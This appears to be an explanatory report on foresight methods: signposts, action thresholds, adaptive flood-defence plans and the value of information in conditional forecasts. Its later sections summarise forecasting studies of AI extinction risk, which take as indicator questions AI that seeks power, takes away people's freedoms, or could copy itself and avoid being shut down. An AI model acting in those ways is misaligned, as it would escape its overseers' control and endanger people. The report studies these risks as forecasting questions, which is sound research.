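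In *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction*, the American political scientist Richard Ned Lebow (2009) defends the opposite view. He argues that the war resulted from three largely independent chains of causes, which at about the same time changed how leaders in Vienna, Berlin and St Petersburg saw their situation. Austria's leaders became determined to destroy Serbia, Germany's became willing to encourage them, and Russia's became willing to risk war to defend Serbia. Lebow thinks the war would not have happened as it did if the Austrian and German changes had come as little as two years apart. He also thinks Europe would have had at least an even chance of a peaceful decade if there had been no war in 1914.

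Lebow also asks why informed people at the time disagreed about whether war was coming if it was inevitable. Many military leaders expected a war, but many diplomats and business people thought trade had made one less likely, and books arguing each case sold very well. Hindsight makes any outcome look more probable than it did beforehand. The disagreement weakens the claim that the war was obvious but not the claim that it was likely, because some people can miss even strong pressures toward war.

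The two sides disagree about how often a dangerous crisis would have occurred, how likely each was to end in war, and how long the leaders would have remained willing to fight. Suppose the conditions for war would have lasted ten years, and each year had a 30 percent chance of producing a crisis that led to war. The probability of peace throughout is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent, so preventing the murders would almost certainly only have delayed the war. If the conditions would have lasted just two years, the probability of peace is 0.7², or 49 percent. That is close to Lebow's even chance of a peaceful decade, which could also reflect a risk of about 7 percent a year for ten years.

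Between 1905 and 1913 the great powers got through two confrontations over Morocco, the Bosnian annexation crisis and the Balkan Wars without a general war. This is some evidence against the kindling view, which holds that any spark would have started one. If each of the four crises had carried an even chance of a general war, the probability of avoiding war in all of them would have been 1/16. Supporters of the kindling view can reply that each crisis left the powers better armed and less willing to back down, so a crisis in 1915 would have been more dangerous than one in 1908.

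The Sarajevo murders were also an unusual trigger. They gave Austrian leaders a reason to attack Serbia and removed a powerful opponent of doing so, since Franz Ferdinand had argued against war. Another border incident would have supplied at most a pretext, so the murders were harder to replace than the image of a match suggests.

Lebow's argument about timing is less convincing for the years after 1914. It may explain why no general war broke out earlier, when only some of the governments were ready to fight. But once all three had changed their outlook, a failed assassination would not by itself have changed it back. Lasting peace would have required something else to make at least one of them more cautious. Russia's rearmament, due for completion around 1917, might have done that by making a German attack too risky. But it was also the reason some German generals wanted to fight before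 Russia became too strong.

Capoccia and Kelemen recommend limiting such "what if" arguments to small changes, ideally options that people at the time considered and narrowly rejected, and to consequences that follow fairly soon. A failed assassination attempt is easily a small enough change, since the bomb had already missed that morning. It is equally safe to say that there would then have been no July crisis over these murders. A forecast for the following decade is much less certain, because it depends on many later branch points, some of which would also have been different without the murders.

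## Signposts and thresholds for action

Planners have to judge which branch is unfolding while there is still time to respond, without the hindsight that historians of July 1914 have. They therefore choose signposts in advance and decide what value of each should trigger a prepared response.

A good signpost is common on one branch and rare on the other. Its strength is its odds multiplier, the probability of seeing it on one branch divided by the probability of seeing it on the other.

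### How much a sign is worth

Suppose a sign appears in 80 percent of cases on branch A and 20 percent of cases on branch B, so its strength is 4. If the two branches are equally likely, seeing the sign raises the probability of branch A from 0.50 to 0.80. If branch A starts at 0.05, the sign raises it only to 0.17. In 1,000 such cases, the sign appears in 40 of the 50 on branch A and 190 of the 950 on branch B, so 40 of the 230 cases with the sign are on branch A.

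The absence of a sign is also evidence. Here it divides the odds of branch A by 4, which lowers a probability of 0.50 to 0.20.

A strong sign can still be too rare to rely on. If it appears in 10 percent of cases on branch A and 1 percent on branch B, its strength is 10, and seeing it raises the probability of branch A from, for example, 0.05 to 0.34. But it doesn't appear in nine out of ten cases on branch A, so a planner who waited for it would usually miss the branch.

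### Assumption-based planning

Around the end of the Cold War, RAND researchers developed a way of choosing signposts for the US Army, whose planners were trying to look up to 30 years ahead. The method starts from an existing plan instead of a set of possible futures. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) divides it into five steps.

1. List the important assumptions behind the plan. An assumption is important if its failure would change the plan significantly.
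2. Find the vulnerable ones, which some plausible event could break within the planning period.
3. Define signposts for each vulnerable assumption.
4. Choose shaping actions, which help to keep an assumption true or, if its failure would be welcome, to break it.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway.

In the second step, planners consider what could happen rather than predict what will. The Army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. That presence could have ended because the Soviet threat disappeared, an enemy overran Europe, the Europeans asked the Americans to leave, or American voters demanded a withdrawal. The Soviet threat did disappear, although planners would not have picked that as the most plausible of the four.

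Dewar and colleagues define a signpost as an event or threshold that clearly indicates a change in an assumption's vulnerability. It has to be hard to misread and genuine, since an opponent may send false signals. Clear signs proved difficult to find in politics. For example, the Army assumed it would keep a primary role in maintaining stability around the world, but the United Nations might take over that role. Dewar and colleagues note that a single UN intervention would not be a clear sign of this, and that even interventions in all of the next seven conflicts would leave room for doubt.

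A hypothetical example shows why. If the UN would intervene in 75 percent of conflicts when it was taking over the role and 50 percent otherwise, each intervention has a strength of only 1.5 (75 divided by 50). If the probability of a takeover starts at 0.05, one intervention raises it to 0.07, and seven in a row raise it to 0.47. Three interventions in four conflicts raise it only to 0.08, because the conflict without an intervention is evidence against a takeover.

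Technical change was easier to monitor. A rival trying to defeat American long-range weapons would have to demonstrate the technology before putting it into service, and the usual interval between the two gives the Army a rough schedule.

Dewar and colleagues also retell a story from Peter Schwartz about Shell, which was considering a very expensive platform for the Troll gas field off Norway. The investment depended on high gas prices, which depended partly on an informal European agreement to limit the Soviet Union to 35 percent of the oil and gas market. Shell's planners reasoned that the limit would be lifted only if Soviet politics loosened, and they listed people who might lead such a change, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as an adviser. The story is a good example of working backwards from an assumption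 to something observable. But one success, told afterwards by someone who had worked for the company, doesn't show how often such lists fail.

Signposts also help planners decide what can wait. Dewar and colleagues ask how soon an assumption could fail, how much warning there would be, and how long the response would take. Planners can wait for the warning if it would leave enough time to complete the response. If it would come too late or not at all, waiting is safe only when the response is quick enough to work after the assumption has failed. They compare hedging to planning a picnic that rain might spoil. Carrying the table indoors takes a minute and can wait for the first drops, but the hosts should clear a room beforehand.

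### Indicator lists in intelligence

Intelligence services face opponents who hide their plans, so they watch for preparations that are hard to hide. Analysts choose a hostile act, such as an invasion, and list what the opponent would have to do first. It might cancel leave, bring ammunition forward, move bridging equipment and set up field hospitals. The analysts record how often each of these happens in normal times, assign someone to watch for it, and raise the alarm when several depart from normal at the same time.

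But an army also does most of these things before a large exercise. If troops move forward before every invasion and in 90 percent of exercises, the movement has a strength of only 1.1. Preparations that make little sense in an exercise are much more useful. In late January 2022, about four weeks before the invasion, American officials reported that Russia had moved blood supplies towards its forces near Ukraine. Donated red blood cells keep for only a few weeks, so an army has little reason to send them to an exercise.

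An opponent can also weaken a warning sign by repeating it without attacking, because the sign then becomes more common on the peaceful branch. Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal before the 1973 war, and Israel raised its alert that spring for an attack that did not come. When Egyptian forces massed again in October, Israeli military intelligence judged almost until the attack that this was another exercise.

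### Adaptive pathways

Unlike warning analysts, who watch for events that may never happen, water managers often expect a change but do not know when it will come. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) addresses this problem by combining signposts with a map of possible sequences of actions. Its central idea is the adaptation tipping point, at which an action no longer meets its objective.

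Analysts set a measurable objective, then run scenarios of climate, population and water demand to find out when the present policy would stop meeting it. They list other actions and estimate when each of those would also fail, which is called its "sell-by date". They draw the results like a metro map, in which each action is a line that ends at its tipping point and interchanges show which other actions remain available. Decision-makers pick a few preferred routes and decide what to do now to keep later options open. They also choose the signposts to monitor and the trigger values at which to switch actions.

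Haasnoot and colleagues tried this on the IJsselmeer, a lake that stores fresh water for much of the Netherlands. The goal was to limit water shortages to about one year in ten. They estimated that the existing policy would work for about 30 years, and that improving it would add about ten more. Raising the lake's level by 10 centimetres would work until some point between 2050 and 2060, and raising it by 1.1 metres would work beyond 2100. There was no reason to start with the largest change, because the country might never need it. Rules on building near the lake could keep that option open cheaply.

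These dates depended heavily on the objective. Newer model results suggested that the existing policy might meet the one-year-in-ten target for about 50 years, and that the original dates fitted a stricter target of one shortage in 100 years.

Lead time is the time an action takes to study, prepare and build. Subtracting it from the date of the tipping point gives the latest date for a decision. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, recommend monitoring that gives weak signals well before that date, so that people can start studying their options, and a strong signal in time for the decision. The Dutch Delta Programme, which manages the country's flood risk and water supply, responded to signs of faster sea-level rise in these stages, commissioning research before changing its construction plans.

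Some signposts track outside conditions, such as sea level, and others track results, such as flood damage. Outside conditions tend to give earlier and less noisy signals. Damage depends on many things, including where people have built, but it may persuade officials more easily because preventing it is their job. But river floods vary so much from year to year, and their records are so short, that Haasnoot and colleagues thought it very difficult to detect climate change in them. Sea level, population and land use change more gradually.

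*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* judges signposts by whether they are measurable, timely, reliable, convincing and connected to an institution that can act. *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* (2019) proposes relevance, observability, completeness and parsimony as criteria. The last two conflict, since adding signposts makes the list more complete but less parsimonious.

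### The Thames Estuary plan

England's flood defence authority, the Environment Agency, published an adaptive plan in 2012 for the Thames Estuary, where defences protect about 1.4 million people. Walls downstream of the Thames Barrier, a set of movable gates in east London, have to hold back storm tides. Upstream, lower walls hold back ordinary high tides, and the agency closes the Barrier against anything higher. The limits in the table come from Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021). Heights are in metres above the British reference level, and the "1-in-1,000 level" is the water level with a 0.1 percent chance of occurring in any year.

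| Work | Must finish before | Deadline in 2012 | Deadline now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise downstream walls by 0.3–0.6 m | 1-in-1,000 level at Southend exceeds 5.24 m | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise upstream walls by 0.5 m | Barrier closures average 50 a year | 2065 | 2050 |
| Improve or replace the Barrier and raise downstream walls by another 1–1.5 m | 1-in-1,000 level at the Barrier exceeds 6.5 m | 2070 | 2070 |
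| Raise upstream walls by another 0.5 m | Barrier closures again average 50 a year | 2100 | 2090 |

The limit of 50 closures leaves enough time for maintenance. Higher upstream walls let the agency admit higher tides and close the Barrier less often. In this report's terms, these limits are tipping points rather than action thresholds, because the work must be complete by the time they are reached. The agency projects when that will happen and counts back to find when to start the work.

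Monitoring has already changed the plan. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a ten-year monitoring review, adopted a higher projection of sea-level rise and a higher estimate of present spring tides, the highest regular tides. Both suggested that upstream work would be needed earlier. The agency then brought the upstream deadline forward by 15 years, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. It also moved the choice between improving and replacing the Barrier from 2050 to 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval. According to the agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, the required wall heights stayed the same, so a change in the forecast alters only the dates.

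The agency also raised its planning time for the downstream work from five years to between 10 and 15. With a deadline of 2040, planning has to start between 2025 and 2030 instead of in 2035, and these dates leave no time for construction.

The closure record shows why the limit is an average. The Barrier closed 50 times in the year from mid-2013 to mid-2014. A rule based on a single year would have called for higher upstream walls immediately. But from its opening in 1982 to 2021, the Barrier closed for flood defence about five times a year on average, and the review found no statistically significant increase.

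Unnecessary closures can also bring the limit closer. The agency has to close the Barrier before the tide arrives, so it adds a margin for forecasting error and sometimes closes for a tide that would have done no harm. Its projections assume that by 2040 every high-tide forecast will be accurate to within 0.2 metres, as almost all were in the five years before the 2021 review. If the agency cannot reduce these unnecessary closures, it may have to raise the upstream walls earlier.

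### Setting an action threshold

How probable a danger should be before a planner responds depends on the cost of two mistakes. Let *C* be the cost of a needless response and *L* the extra loss from responding too late. If the danger has probability *p*, responding now wastes (1 − *p*)*C* on average, and failing to respond loses *pL*. Responding is better when

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *C* / *L*

so the threshold, expressed as odds, is the cost of a needless response divided by the loss from a late one.

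If a needless response costs €1 million and a late one loses €9 million, a planner should respond when the probability of danger exceeds 0.10 (odds of 1/9). The sign of strength 4 raised that probability from 0.05 to 0.17, which is enough to justify a response. In the 1,000 cases described earlier, responding to the sign leads to 190 needless responses and 10 misses, costing €280 million in total. Never responding would cost €450 million, and always responding would cost €950 million. A planner can therefore be right to use a signpost even when 83 percent of its alarms are false. If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold would be 0.50, and this sign alone would not justify a response.

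This rule assumes the planner must decide now. A planner who can wait for better evidence and still respond in time should usually wait. The relevant probability is then the chance that the danger will arrive before a response started at the next opportunity would be ready.

Haasnoot and colleagues give an example of a tipping point expected in about 50 years, at the earliest in 40 and at the latest in 60. If the response takes 30 years and planners review the decision every ten, they can safely wait for the review in year 10, because a response begun then would be ready by year 40. If they wait until year 20, the response will be ready in year 50, which is too late in about half of the futures. They should therefore start at the year 10 review if being late would cost more than starting ten years too soon.

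Planners convert lead time into a threshold on a gauge by subtracting from the limit the change they expect during the response. Sea level at Southend rose by about 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018. At that rate it would rise 11 centimetres during a 30-year project, so planners could start when the water was 11 centimetres below the limit. But the highest projection in the 2021 review, a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, implies an average of about 13 millimetres a year after 2018. At that rate, the water would rise 11 centimetres in a little over eight years. A threshold based only on the current level can fail when the rate of change increases.

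Averaging closures over ten years reduces the effect of one unusual winter, but if closures were rising steadily, the average would lag about four and a half years behind the current figure. Projecting closures forward avoids some of this delay but makes the decision depend more heavily on a model. Brand and Haigh describe a tool that simulates many possible futures for the Barrier, including tidal cycles, storm surges, river flow and better forecasting, and gives minimum, average and maximum numbers of closures.

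### Signs that nobody is watching for

Planners who take their signposts from their own scenarios may overlook a future they never imagined. Rowe, Wright and Derbyshire (2017), in *Enhancing Horizon Scanning by utilizing pre-developed scenarios*, examined 22 studies that combined scenarios with horizon scanning, the continuous search for early signs of change. Only six gave any detail on how to identify such signs. Rowe and colleagues concluded that the existing advice leads either to an unfocused search or to a "focussed but naive" one, limited to what the scenarios already suggested.

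One way to find signposts is to start from the organisation's objectives. Participants imagine an extreme success and an extreme failure for each objective, work backwards through the possible causes, and look for a second chain of causes that would lead to the same result. The earliest event in each chain becomes a signpost.

In an exercise at a British university after the 2017 general election, participants imagined a severe financial loss. In one chain of causes, deadlock over Brexit brought down the minority government, and Labour won the next election and abolished tuition fees without fully replacing the money. They chose worsening deadlock and a shrinking government majority as early warnings.

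Both signs appeared in 2019, and an early election followed, but the Conservatives won it with a large majority. The signs were good evidence that an election was coming but poor evidence of who would win. A planner could have noticed this beforehand by calculating the signs' strength separately at each fork. At the fork between a Labour and a Conservative victory, a sign that is about equally likely to appear before either result has a strength close to 1.

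Rowe and colleagues accept that their method finds only dangers that have already left some trace. They suggest asking knowledgeable outsiders which forces matter, then looking for any that insiders rate much lower. For dangers that leave no trace, they recommend limiting how much the organisation can lose from any event. This advice is sensible, but one workshop does not show that the method finds signs that others miss. Their other main illustration, a British bank that might have foreseen the collapse in house prices after 2007, relies on hindsight.

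### Thresholds that pass without a response

A signpost is useless if nobody acts on it. Rowe and colleagues note that the people who scan for signals tend to be junior, while senior managers are busy with immediate problems, and that conflicting information makes it hard to justify a change of strategy. Haasnoot and colleagues add that policymakers sometimes keep their targets vague, making it hard to tell when a policy has failed. Officials can also postpone a threshold on paper by relaxing the objective, since every action can meet a weaker target for longer.

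Advocates of adaptive planning reply that decisions are easier when preparation is complete and someone is responsible for making them. In *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways*, Hermans, Haasnoot and colleagues (2017) therefore ask who should monitor what, when and for whom. Haasnoot and colleagues also advise having plans ready for moments when action is easier, such as after a dry year or when an old sluice needs maintenance anyway.

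Responsibility is harder to assign when several owners have to act. The Environment Agency maintains only 12 percent of the fixed defences along the Thames Estuary by number and 39 percent by length. In London, an 1879 law allows it to maintain a neglected wall and charge the owner. Elsewhere on the estuary it has no express power to make owners carry out maintenance, so the water could reach a monitored threshold while some walls were still in poor repair.

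## Choosing which events to watch: conditional forecasts

The strength of a signpost measures how far the forecast will move if the sign appears, but a strong sign may almost never appear. Someone forecasting an outcome decades away could watch hundreds of earlier events but has time for only a few. Forecasters choose among them using a score that combines how much an event would change the forecast with how likely the event is.

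Suppose the foreign company from the budget example wants to build a factory that will pay off only if the country stays in its customs union until 2040. The company's ultimate question, the long-term one it cares about, is "Will the country leave the customs union by 2040?" An indicator is an event that people could observe much sooner and would change the forecast, such as an anti-union party entering the government by 2030.

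The company's forecaster thinks there is a 0.10 chance that the country leaves and a 0.25 chance that the party enters government. If the party enters, the forecaster would raise the chance of leaving to 0.22. As with the minister's resignation, the two conditional forecasts must average out to the present one, so the chance of leaving if the party stays out is (0.10 − 0.25 × 0.22)/0.75, or 0.06.

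### Value of information

The score starts by measuring the distance between the present forecast, *p*, and a new one, *q*:

D(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two forecasts are equal and grows as they move apart. Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If *q* is the right probability, D is the average improvement in score from switching from *p* to *q*.

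The value of information is the average of this distance over the two possible answers. If *c* is the indicator and *U* the ultimate event, then

VOI = P(*c*) × D(P(*U* given *c*), P(*U*)) + P(not *c*) × D(P(*U* given not *c*), P(*U*))

For the anti-union party, this is 0.25 × 0.0618 + 0.75 × 0.0102 = 0.0231. The number means little until we compare it with the largest value possible. A perfect indicator would settle the ultimate question, moving the forecast to 1 or 0. Its value is

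maximum = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

which is 0.325 when *p* is 0.10. The party's entry therefore has 0.0231/0.325, or 7.1 percent, of the maximum value. In other words, the forecaster expects the answer to remove about 7 percent of the uncertainty. The percentage makes it possible to compare people who start from very different forecasts. Someone who begins at 0.001 is already nearly certain, and no indicator could be worth more than 0.008 to them.

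A military coup before 2030 would change the forecast far more than the party's entry, but it scores much lower:

| Indicator | Probability | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't | VOI | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-union party enters government | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.0231 | 7.1% |
| Military coup | 0.002 | 0.80 | 0.0986 | 0.0027 | 0.8% |

In 998 of 1,000 futures, no coup occurs and the forecast barely changes. Of the 100 futures in which the country leaves, only about 2 include a coup, while the party is in government in 55. An unlikely event can still score well if it accounts for a large share of the risk of the final outcome.

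A low score is a poor reason to stop watching for a coup, because the score measures changes in a forecast without considering how they would affect decisions. If the company would abandon the factory once the probability of leaving rose above 0.30, a coup would change its decision, but the party's entry would not.

### Asking experts for indicators

Popular forecasting websites carry hundreds of questions about AI, but mostly because people find them interesting in themselves. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested whether interviews with experts would produce better indicators of whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They defined this as a fall in the world's population below 5,000 with AI as a direct cause.

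The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or on risks to humanity's survival, and three "superforecasters", people with exceptional records on short-term questions. In an hour, each interviewee gave a probability of extinction and then named an event, at least 10 percent likely, that would change that probability a lot. The interviewer usually asked for an event by 2030, then one by 2050 given that the first had happened, then one by 2070 given the first two. Each interview produced one path through a scenario tree, which the study calls a conditional tree. The institute offered $1,000 for the most valuable questions.

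Interviewees rarely stated an event precisely enough for anyone to judge later whether it had happened, so the researchers wrote the final questions. They turned one expert's idea of AI systems taking away people's freedoms into a list of thresholds, such as an asset freeze affecting at least 1 percent of a country's population for more than a year. They also adjusted thresholds to avoid questions with a nearly certain answer, and ended up with 75 questions.

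Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question, estimating the probability of the event and the probability of extinction if it happened. The researchers used these quick ratings, along with ratings by colleagues standing in for worried experts, to choose a smaller set of questions, and the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of those. The final comparison covered 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular ones from the websites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. This table gives the superforecasters' average ratings for four of the interview questions and two of the popular ones. The third column is the factor by which the event would multiply their estimated probability of extinction.

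| Indicator | Probability | Factor | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and the response does not reduce the risk | 6% | 23 | 6.34% |
| AI systems take away many people's freedoms by 2030 | 16% | 13 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 33% | 2.5 | 1.68% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI that seeks power, by 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 1.59% |
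| AI passes a specified Turing test before 2030 (popular) | 43% | 1.1 | 0.27% |
| AI matches human intelligence before 2040 (popular) | 53% | 1.0 | 0.14% |

The last two rows show the opposite problem to the coup. The chance that AI would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation, was close to even, but the superforecasters said the result would hardly change their estimate of the risk of extinction.

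Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = .025, so a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 40 if there were no real difference). Among questions with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

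Some of these averages depend heavily on one person. On the question about lost freedoms, one superforecaster's answer scored 25 percent of the maximum, while the other seven averaged about 0.5 percent. That person gave the event a 0.5 percent chance but said it would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1 percent to 10 percent. The event therefore accounted for half of this person's total extinction risk (0.005 × 0.10 = 0.0005, out of 0.001), which is why such an unlikely event scored so high. Without that answer, the average for the 2030 interview questions would fall by about a third but would still be several times the average for the popular questions.

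The comparison also gave the interview questions an advantage. Most had done well in the quick ratings, whereas the researchers chose the popular questions largely for how many people used them. As McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge, a deliberate search for informative questions should beat a collection not assembled for that purpose. The result suggests that popularity is a poor guide to which events are worth watching, but it does not show which of the 13 questions is best, because no difference between any two of them was statistically significant.

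The ratings were also unstable. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between a superforecaster's quick ratings and the longer ones two months later was only 0.03. Every superforecaster who rated the question about deep learning revenue in the quick round gave it a value of zero, but it ranked second among the 2030 questions in the longer round.

Part of the difficulty is that the probabilities are tiny. The eight superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25 percent on average, and people have little practice in distinguishing 0.1 percent from 0.4 percent. Many participants also began with conditional forecasts that contradicted their own overall estimates. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent cannot also say that an indicator has a 20 percent chance of occurring and would raise the risk to 10 percent, because those two figures imply a risk of at least 2 percent.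 The survey software flagged such answers and asked for revisions.

The study measured how much people expected to change their minds, but did not test whether their forecasts were accurate or whether the changes would make them more accurate. A question can score highly because a forecaster is badly wrong about what it would reveal. When the 2030 questions resolve, the researchers can make a first check by asking the same people for new forecasts and comparing them with the conditional ones.

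The method takes a lot of work. The study used more than 20 interviews, 75 carefully worded questions and hours of rating. Experts were much more willing to be interviewed than to rate questions, so the 11 who rated any each rated only three or six. McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews with one or two questions each, and suggest that language models or paid crowds could help write and filter questions.

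The experts' ratings suggest that a question's value of information depends on the forecaster. The experts put the probability of extinction at about 17 percent, much higher than the superforecasters did. Their highest-scoring question was whether the world would still have no "aligned" general AI by 2070, meaning one that is broadly capable and reliably does what people intend. It scored 14.7 percent of the maximum among experts and 0.4 percent among superforecasters, who saw a "yes" as a sign of slightly lower risk. The researchers suggest that the superforecasters pictured a world with no general AI at all, while a worried expert might picture one full of unaligned systems.

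### Events that would move two opposing groups

The institute had studied this kind of disagreement directly in an eight-week project in spring 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The project recruited 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation) by 2100, and 11 who were concerned that it would. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, and the concerned participants were all experts in the field. Both groups read, argued online and by video, and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The median sceptic's estimate of the probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 percent.

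For each group, the most informative event before 2030 was a change of mind by people like themselves. Sceptics would learn most if the typical superforecaster put the risk at 5 percent or more, and concerned participants would learn most if at least three of five named researchers on AI alignment halved their estimates. These answers are reasonable, since such people would presumably have seen new evidence. But they make poor signposts, because a planner would rather watch for the event that changes a respected forecaster's mind than learn of it afterwards.

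The project also produced real cases like the coup. The median sceptic said that two AI disasters, the second much deadlier or costlier than the first, would raise the risk from 0.1 to 1.3 percent. But the sceptics gave such disasters only about a 0.25 percent chance, and the question scored just 0.01 percent of the maximum. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags" and list them separately from the questions with the highest value of information, which is a sensible way to avoid overlooking them.

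The concerned participants gave conflicting forecasts of how these disasters would change the risk of catastrophe. After about ten minutes' thought, their median forecast was a 37 percent risk if the disasters happened. In a longer exercise of about an hour, with slightly more detailed wording, it was 17 percent, below their starting estimate. A disaster would be evidence that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into acting. In reply to a reader's comment on the later study, the Forecasting Research Institute said the concerned group had lowered its estimate mostly for the second reason. The reversal matters for planners because an indicator is little use as a warning if the people watching it cannot tell whether it means higher or lower risk.

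Rosenberg and colleagues used a second score, the value of discrimination, to find events that might bring the groups closer together. It compares two people's present disagreement with the disagreement they can expect once the answer to a question is known. The question that scored highest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

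One typical pair consisted of a sceptic at 0.2 percent and a concerned participant at 22.9 percent, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If testers reached that conclusion, the gap would widen to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly at all. If they did not, it would narrow to about 19. The sceptic gave the finding a 15 percent chance and the concerned participant 31.5 percent. The study combines these into 22 percent, so the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, which means that learning the answer would narrow the gap by about one point on average.

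That narrowing comes entirely from the two people's different estimates of how likely the finding is. If they agreed on its probability, each person's conditional forecasts would average to their present forecast, and the expected gap in percentage points would stay the same. The gap is expected to shrink because the concerned participant also gives the bad news a higher probability than the pair's combined estimate, and so has to revise their forecast more if the years pass without it.

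If the alignment researchers changed their minds, the concerned group's median forecast would instead fall to 6 percent. If they didn't, it would rise to about 32 percent. The sceptics would stay at 0.1 percent either way. The sceptics gave the change a 3 percent chance, and the concerned group gave it 20 percent. If the true probability is between those estimates, the researchers will most likely not change their minds, and the concerned group will become more worried, widening the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

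Even the best question that resolves before 2030 would thus close only about 5 percent of the disagreement. The groups differed less about the next thousand years, over which the sceptics put the chance of a severely bad outcome from AI at 30 percent and the concerned participants put it at 40 percent. Much of their disagreement was about timing, and events in the 2020s can provide only limited evidence about the rest of the century.

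An advance in AI that both groups consider unlikely can still have almost no value of information for their forecasts of catastrophe. One question was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving one of a set of famous mathematical problems, including the Millennium Prize problems. The median concerned participant gave this a 10 percent chance and the median sceptic 20 percent. The median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent if AI solved such a problem and 24 percent if not, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12 percent if AI did and 0.10 percent if not.

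### Clusters of questions

Because one near-term event is weak evidence about the long-term future, a planner can watch several at once. The foresight researcher Peter Scoblic and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who also worked on both of the institute's studies, proposed this in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020) as a way to combine scenario planning with forecasting. Planners first write scenarios of different long-term futures. For each scenario, they then write a cluster of short-term questions whose answers would be early signs that the world was heading towards it. Forecasters estimate probabilities for the questions, and the planners watch which scenario's signs are appearing.

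Conditional forecasts resolve part of the old quarrel between Wack's followers and the forecasters. Forecasters can put probabilities on specific events in the next year or two instead of on a whole story about 2040, and soon learn whether they were right. But someone still has to judge how strongly each outcome favours one future over another, and that judgement is as hard to check as before.

The questions in a cluster should also differ from one another, since ten signs of the same development are little more useful than one. McCaslin and colleagues found evidence of this when they asked seven of their superforecasters about four indicators together: lost freedoms, AI-caused deaths, power-seeking AI, and cheap pathogens capable of causing extinction. Each superforecaster estimated the probability of each of the 16 combinations of these events happening or not, and the probability of extinction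 in each case. If all four events happened, the average estimate of extinction would be 10.7 times as high. Multiplying the four factors from the separate ratings would give more than 1,400, which would push the probability above 1. A few extreme answers inflate the separate factors, but the events also overlap, because other AI disasters would be less surprising if AI had already killed a million people.

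If none of the four events happened, the estimate would fall to about 0.3 times its starting value. Two of the seven had raised their starting estimates about fourfold since the main survey, from 0.1 to 0.4 percent and from 1 to 4.2 percent. McCaslin and colleagues think recent events or working through the scenarios could explain the increases.

Writing and checking many related questions is tedious, and language models can now do some of it. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025) presents a system that generates sets of logically connected questions, including conditional ones, and tests whether an AI forecaster's answers are consistent. One test is the averaging rule that fixed the 0.06 in the customs union example. The system can catch contradictions without waiting for events, and forecasters with fewer contradictions also tended to be more accurate.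 It does not choose questions for their value of information, so the company in the customs union example would still have to decide which ones to watch.

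## Systematic errors in judging forks

Most of the probabilities in a political or business tree come from someone's judgement, and the way a planner describes a fork can change the estimate. People tend to give too much probability to a possibility that is described in detail or split into parts, and too little to an outcome when they multiply the probabilities of a long series of stages to reach it. A planner who guards against only one of these errors can easily make the other.

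### Why a detailed story seems more likely

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about discrimination. Most readers rated "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". The first statement cannot be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

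Professional forecasters also make the error of judging two events together more probable than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning*, describe a test at a 1982 forecasting congress. Some participants estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations during 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The typical estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together. The invasion made the suspension easier to believe by supplying a reason for it, but adding a required event cannot make a scenario more probable.

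Researchers still disagree about why people do this. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* lists three kinds of explanation: people judge by resemblance to a stereotype, they misread the question, or they use rules of thumb that work well in noisy everyday conditions. Someone who sees both statements about Linda might take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist". Misreading of this kind explains the forecasters' judgments less well, because each forecaster saw only one of the two statements.

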